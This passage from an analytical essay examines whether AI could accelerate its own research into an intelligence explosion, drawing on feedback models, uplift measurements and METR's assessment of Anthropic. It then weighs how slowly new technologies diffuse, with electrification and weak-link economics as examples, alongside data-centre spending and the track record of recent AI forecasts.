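| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years | ever slower |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years | diverges after 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years | diverges after 1.7 years |

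If r is 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 6/(1 − 0.71) months, or about 20. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit outside the model must slow progress before then. If r is below 1, the feedback still exists, but progress slows down.

Diminishing returns alone don't prevent an explosion. Even if r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Their finding makes an explosion less likely, but it would rule one out only if the difficulty grew faster than AI's capacity for research.

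A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes much harsher diminishing returns. Suppose a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence. Squaring the intelligence then only doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is barely faster than a straight line. The author finds it very plausible that designing machines resembles chess, where adding computing power improves play less and less. But this argument depends on the scale used for intelligence, because when a chess rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially.

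### Computing power and retraining time

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that AI research needs both researchers to come up with ideas worth testing and computing power to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

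Under this formula, if the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so r must exceed 1.82 for progress to accelerate. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the model diverges after nearly 15 years instead of 20 months. If r is 1.2, progress slows.

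But companies keep adding chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts the growth in computing power at threefold a year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. In his example, computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast. Research then goes 5.1 times as fast, but AI labour contributes only a factor of 2, and the other factor of about 2.5 comes from chips that have to be paid for and built.

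The same figures allow a rough estimate of r. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model dates from January 2023, assumed that the efficiency of AI software doubles about once a year. Tripling computing power each year adds 0.71 doublings of research input a year. If human labour did not grow, r would be 1/0.71, or 1.4. If labour also tripled every year, research input would grow by 1.58 doublings a year and r would be 0.63. Plausible assumptions about staff growth therefore put r on either side of 1, but under Greenblatt's formula neither value is high enough for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

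Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives a much lower estimate. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has an r of 1, his estimate is an r of 0.1 to 0.2. But with an r of 0.2, research input would have to grow 32-fold a year to double software quality annually. Research input has surely not grown that fast, so Naam's estimate probably includes factors that slow the loop besides diminishing returns.

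Retraining also slows progress, because developers must train a new model before they can benefit from most improvements. Suppose r is 2 but every doubling needs an extra month for training. Ten doublings then take 30 months instead of 20, and the growth rate settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. With a fixed delay like this, the curve becomes extremely steep but never vertical, unless better software also shortens the training.

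### Davidson's fast but continuous takeoff

Davidson's model simulates the whole AI industry, including the feedback from AI that does AI research. He ranks systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. He estimates that automating all cognitive tasks would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, with values around 10,000 times the most likely.

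In Davidson's simulation, two feedback loops speed up AI progress. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and increasingly capable systems take over research on software and chips. AI typically takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson expects AI far beyond human level one to twelve months later. AI's abilities rise continuously throughout, but they improve more in two of those years than they would in decades at the ordinary pace.

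The speed comes mostly from the size of the AI workforce. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. If a company trains a human-level AI with 10³² operations over four months, a tenth of the same chips can then run about 100 million copies, each using 10¹⁶ operations a second. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers currently need two years to double the quality of software, and that diminishing returns will make a doubling 100 times harder by the time such AI exists. A doubling would then take 4 million researcher-years, which 100 million copies could supply in about two weeks, though Davidson gives a rounded figure of a month.

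This calculation assumes that a workforce 5,000 times as large gets results 5,000 times as fast. If speed grew only with the square root of the workforce, research would go 71 times as fast and the first doubling would take nearly three years. Davidson's model includes a similar penalty for adding workers, and setting it to an extreme value is one of the few ways to prevent the explosion in his simulation.

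Another way is to let the tasks AI can't do limit the speed of the whole process. Davidson represents this with a parameter, ρ, which he sets at −0.5 based on similar cases in economics. At that value, infinitely fast AI would make research four times as fast if it did half the work and 100 times as fast if it did 90%, assuming the rest of the work stayed unchanged. Research could therefore speed up only modestly for years before AI learned to do the last few tasks.

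Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, many of them educated guesses. He expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, but they did so much earlier. The model also assumes that ability depends fairly smoothly on effective compute. Yudkowsky mainly worries that somebody will find a new kind of AI to which this relationship doesn't apply, and the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

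### Extrapolating uplift

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a simpler way to forecast when coding will be automated. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. The milestone it forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

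Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift at the milestone at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows what happens if only one number changes.

| Assumption | Months until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
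| Current uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Milestone requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The milestone's date moves by only a few years across a very wide range of current uplifts, if the exponential trend continues. The doubling time is the weak point because it comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

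Staff who exaggerate by a constant proportion don't distort the doubling time, but growing enthusiasm would make it look too short. The group's full model adds other evidence, such as AI companies' revenue. It also now simulates the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### What staff report and what experiments measure

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Anthropic asked seven researchers how much it helped them. Six gave numbers, from 15% to about 100%, with a median of 25%. According to Kwa, the median respondent in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff said AI had quadrupled their output.

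People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong. In a randomised experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice.

METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

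Better measurement has become difficult because many programmers don't want to work without AI and, as METR (2026) reported in February, are declining to take part in a new experiment for that reason. Those who benefit most from AI are the most likely to stay away, which lowers the measured speedup. The experiment suggested a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR considers this very weak evidence. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and people who ran several agents at once couldn't time their tasks reliably.

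METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the agent made staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The figures cover only tasks for which staff chose to use the agent. Someone who becomes ten times as fast at tasks that took a tenth of their working time saves only about 9% of their total time.

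### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by using Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per contributor per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, their overall uplift in a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) is a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

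If researchers divide their time sensibly, an eightfold increase in code rules out a strict bottleneck, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. With such a bottleneck, faster coding would soon stop helping. Even if coding were instant, researchers could only move the half of their time they had spent coding to the other work. That would double the other work, so they would need only twice as much code.

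Kwa repeated the calculation for different elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily extra code can replace other research work.

| Elasticity | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code substitutes for other work, because people can produce eight times as much code in two ways. If substitution is hard, they spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster. If it is easy, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough.

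Lines of code are a weak measure of uplift. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and in a version of the model that distinguishes important code from routine code, uplift falls to about 2. Because code has become easy or fun to produce, staff may also write some that hardly matters. A sceptic could even take the eightfold output as evidence that people are not dividing their time sensibly. Kwa thinks about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate of uplift, though some of his colleagues disagree.

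Research speeds up by less than researchers do. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, researchers who are 2.8 times as fast make research only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's calculation therefore fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace. In Kwa's model, the AI Futures Project's milestone, a coding uplift of 20, would make researchers 4.5 times as fast and software progress about 2.3 times as fast if AI gave no help on other work.

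In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast, compared with the survey's figure of 4. He said that if the survey were right, overall AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast and he would greatly shorten his timelines.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR first measured progress and then asked how much of it came from AI. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

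METR estimates a 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

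Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge the case for 80%. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. That reading is difficult to defend once unreleased models are included. The result surprised some close observers, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

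Anthropic's safety policy calls acceleration "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, the company said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, one indicator in the private version of that document implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

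Doubling the pace of AI progress would require making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from both better software and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' productivity must rise by roughly the square of the software speedup, a factor Cotra puts at 4 to 9 after widening the range for uncertainty. She raises it to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

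| Evidence | Date | What it covers | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Anthropic researchers | autumn 2025 | own productivity | 1.25 |
| METR's experiment | early 2026 | programming tasks | 1.04 to 1.2, biased low |
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | own output | 4 |
| Redwood Research | 2026, after Mythos Preview | all research labour | 1.55 |
| Kwa | second quarter of 2026 | researchers, help with coding only | about 2.5 |
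| Cotra | autumn 2026 | all research labour | about 10 |

The estimates cover different work and different models, but the gap between Kwa's and Cotra's is still large. If uplift rose from 2.5 in the second quarter to 10 in October, its excess over 1 would have doubled about every two months, much faster than Kokotajlo assumed. Either uplift grew very fast over the summer, or AI labour caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

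Tadepalli argues that AI labour played a smaller role. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionately more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli finds that counting computing power for experiments cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Greenblatt's exponents imply a similar share. If labour and experimental computing power grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

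It is easier to copy AI software than to make more chips. If recursive self-improvement relies on running ever more experiments, it can accelerate progress only as fast as companies can buy and power the hardware.

### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. In his September 2026 essay, he asks whether this self-improvement would lead to runaway acceleration even if AI did all the research. Besides estimating the loop's strength, he argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of real research, that each gain in ability produces less acceleration than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

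Naam wrote this six weeks before METR published its assessment. The measured speedup at Anthropic weakens his claim about acceleration, and Epoch had already found that progress across the industry sped up after 2024. Neither finding shows runaway progress. Salvaggio also sees reason for caution because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion when the assessment appeared.

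Progress can also accelerate greatly when self-improvement is too weak to sustain the acceleration. Suppose r is 0.5 and AI suddenly makes research effort ten times as large. A doubling of software quality that would have taken six months now takes 0.6 months. The next three doublings take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months, and the fifth takes 9.6 months, longer than the original six. Software would improve 16-fold in the first nine months, and anyone measuring it then might reasonably think an explosion had begun.

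The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a strong feedback loop from AI that does AI research, because such research resembles mathematics. According to Smith, Patel argues that wherever AI could practise thousands of times and check its answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. A developer can likewise measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting unseen text. Patel (2026) predicts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI good at this research could compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year.

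The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and in getting training data. Patel suggests several general measures, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he cites a study he helped fund, which compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but the data improved mainly through filtering and the use of model-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job could also make these improvements.

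Patel's reply on data is stronger than his reply on measures. Developers can use a clear measure to check whether a system has improved, but not to work out how to improve it. Epoch's board-game test already resembles the video-game measure he proposes, but models have shown little sign of learning from it. A researcher must also choose which experiments to run with limited computing power, whereas the models in Hong's test tended to stick with their first attempt.

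Anthropic's next results should help settle the question. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If self-improvement is as weak as Naam thinks, Anthropic's pace should level off or fall back unless its chip supply grows faster. If the pace kept rising while the chip supply grew at its usual rate, that would be strong evidence for Good's argument.

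## How long the use of a technology takes to follow its abilities

Even if AI improved itself as quickly as Good expected, people would still have to put it to use. The spread of a technology into ordinary use, called diffusion, can be slow even while the technology's abilities grow quickly, because a new technology is often worth little until its users rebuild something around it. Economists' standard example is the electrification of American factories.

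### Forty years from the power station to the payoff

Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories drove all their machines with one steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

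Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and at first they used motors only to turn the existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Later, under "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Finally, "unit drive" gave every machine its own motor.

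Most of the benefit of factory electrification came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

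Factories were slow to switch to electricity because few owners wanted to scrap working steam-powered plants, and because electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, adds that architects and engineers had to work out the details of electrification separately for many kinds of factory, and that it took years to train enough of them.

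| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity came to supply more than half of factory power, but output per hour rose by only 28%. In the next ten years it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because factories often added motors to the equipment they already had. An observer in 1919 could have measured wide adoption and wrongly concluded that electricity did little for productivity.

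The surge had other causes besides electricity. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped make industrial labour 50 to 70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers then had more reason to reorganise work. Still, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause such as electrification. This history shows that a technology's effects can arrive quickly after a long delay. Growth in manufacturing output relative to labour and capital combined rose from under 1% a year to over 5%.

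### One slow step in ten

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that AI's effect on the economy will depend mostly on the tasks it can't do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his case. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

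Jones's explanation is that production has "weak links", tasks that hold back the total however well everything else goes. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount done of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so that every task is essential.

Suppose a product takes ten steps and σ is ½. The formula then simplifies to Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Y₁₀). If people do 10 units of each step, output is 1. The table shows what happens when machines take over some steps and do 10 times as much, 100 times as much or an unlimited amount.

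| Steps automated | Machines do 10 times as much | 100 times as much | Unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |

With nine steps automated, increasing what each of them produces from 100 times as much to an unlimited amount raises total output only from 9.2 to 10. Automating the tenth step raises it far more. The figures in the table apply if workers stay at their current steps. If everyone moved to the one remaining step, output could reach 100 instead of 10, provided they could all do that step and it needed only labour.

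The same reasoning applies to whole industries. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. In another of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. With σ at ½, an unlimited supply of half the inputs would double output. The 19% must therefore reflect tighter bottlenecks or a smaller gain in the automated half. Results like these depend heavily on such assumptions.

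Jones and Tonetti also looked for weak links in historical data. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. By this account, growth comes mainly from giving machines new tasks. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

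### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a long delay, but they base their case on how organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. In a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan divided the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

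| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | experiments on uplift | able models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | people make simple apps with AI | surveys | users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | software tailored to each person | economic statistics | organisations, laws and norms must change |

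Mistakes matter most where they can hurt people, as in medicine and driving. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could extend road trials only as fast as was safe. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades.

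Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep rising quickly, because a better model can't remove barriers outside it. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that readers who adopted their view after a disappointing model release had misunderstood it. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

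### Whether AI can do the adapting

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI self-improvement within two to ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital must pay for it, connect it to its systems and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type the question. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though the sample reportedly included only doctors who already used such models. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

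The group argues that AI spreads this way because people can work with it much as a lawyer works with a paralegal, and that more capable systems would then adapt themselves to the organisation. Sarma and colleagues describe the same hope, that advanced AI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. The group also doubts that learning from experience has to be slow, since some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice.

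In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own research. If that research produced superintelligent AI, the AI could help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The group concedes that factories would be harder to change.

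Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Electrification is another reason to doubt the paralegal comparison. The first factory motors were also easy to adopt, because they turned the old shafts and left everything else alone, but for the same reason they achieved little. An assistant that fits into existing work may have a similarly small effect until someone redesigns the work. The AI Futures Project's best answer is that capable AI, unlike a motor, could redesign the work. Present systems are some way from that, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's longer research tasks.

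### Adoption and its effects in late 2026

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had over a billion monthly users in October. ChatGPT's total has grown about sixfold since it reached 200 million, which counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's points. They had noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but needed roughly another year to reach 200 million, and suggested that the first rush consisted of curious people.

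In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including over 60% of computing and publishing firms.

AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% in three years. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two.

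These comparisons somewhat favor AI, because a household had to buy a computer before it could use one, while a chatbot is often free and runs on devices people already own. Adoption also varies widely among users. Coding assistants became common among programmers within one to four years, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to install AI systems.

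The study of American adults also shows that wide adoption can leave productivity almost unchanged. People used AI in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. On the assumption that AI saves a quarter of that time, this implied a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10 percentage points.

AI has had little measured effect on company profits or national output so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Most of the measured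 effect therefore comes from building AI rather than using it.

So far, these figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Early adoption has been very fast but adaptation slow, and the share of companies where AI affected profit hardly changed while METR's time horizon grew many times over. But the figures are a weak test of the AI Futures Project's forecast, which starts with adoption inside AI companies, where METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a much larger effect. Weak results across the economy could also reflect the early stage of a change like electrification, in which the costs of reorganising come years before the gains.

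### Data centres compared with fibre

Technology companies are building for much heavier use of AI than there is today. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. All but Oracle plan capital spending in 2026 that totals up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

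Spare optical fibre costs little, but idle AI chips are very expensive. Nvidia, the main supplier, took in about $108 billion from data centres in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A company that doubts future demand can delay buying chips, but it still has to pay for the buildings and power it has already leased. Companies rarely publish how much their chips are used, so outsiders would struggle to spot a glut early, as they did when carriers kept their traffic secret.

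Fibre also lasts much longer than AI chips. Buyers of bankrupt networks could wait years for traffic to grow. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, so chips bought too early would be nearly worthless by the time demand caught up. Buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, but an AI crash would probably still leave less for later users than the telecom crash did.

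Global Crossing had borrowed heavily to build its network and had little other income. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are in a stronger position because they have large, profitable businesses. Even so, the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than their operations bring in and must use savings or borrow. Long leases resemble debt because the rent is due whether or not customers appear.

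Demand is harder to judge. Suppose half of the $740 billion goes on equipment that lasts six years and half on buildings and power supplies that last 25. Recovering one year's spending would then take about $76 billion a year, before electricity, wages or profit. Each further year of spending at that level would add another $76 billion a year. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July. Cloud companies also use the chips for their own products and rent them to other customers. The investment could therefore pay off, but only if sales keep growing fast.

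Paying customers are better evidence of demand than the traffic claims of the 1990s, but the danger that ruined the fibre companies remains. If competition keeps cutting the price of AI, use could grow greatly while the builders earn too little to cover their costs.

### Why growth forecasts are so far apart

Predictions of AI's effect on growth range from almost no effect to a transformed economy. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher on the first estimate and 7% higher on the second.

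Longer-term forecasts differ even more. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, compares its author's forecast with the fastest of Jones's scenarios.

| Case | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person since 1870 | 2% | 35 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues past patterns, 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
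| Jones's fastest scenario, 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Bayesian Investor, 2040 | at least 30% | 2.6 years or less |

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth. Jones and Tonetti's model does include feedback, with automation producing more ideas, which lead to more automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

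The main dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do those last tasks. Bayesian Investor expects much faster growth than Jones does because he expects earlier automation. Technologists who forecast AGI often assume a machine that can do nearly everything, which removes most weak links by definition. Economists look at past automation, which always left people with essential work, and point to limits that intelligence alone may not remove. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources and that political change takes time. Past technologies can't resolve this dispute, because none of them could take over most cognitive work.

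Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may bring the harms forward, since damage to one link can break a whole chain. AI must master nearly every task to raise output greatly, but a system that excels only at software could already help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

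## How recent AI forecasts have fared and what timescales they support

Futurists tended to predict advances in older technologies too early, while energy agencies and telephone consultants expected far too little. Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events up to October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

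Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own answers, which were bolder than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
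| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
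| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on output and employment | most forecasters: none by now | none so far |

The largest miss was in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, and it took less than two. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the breakthrough. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

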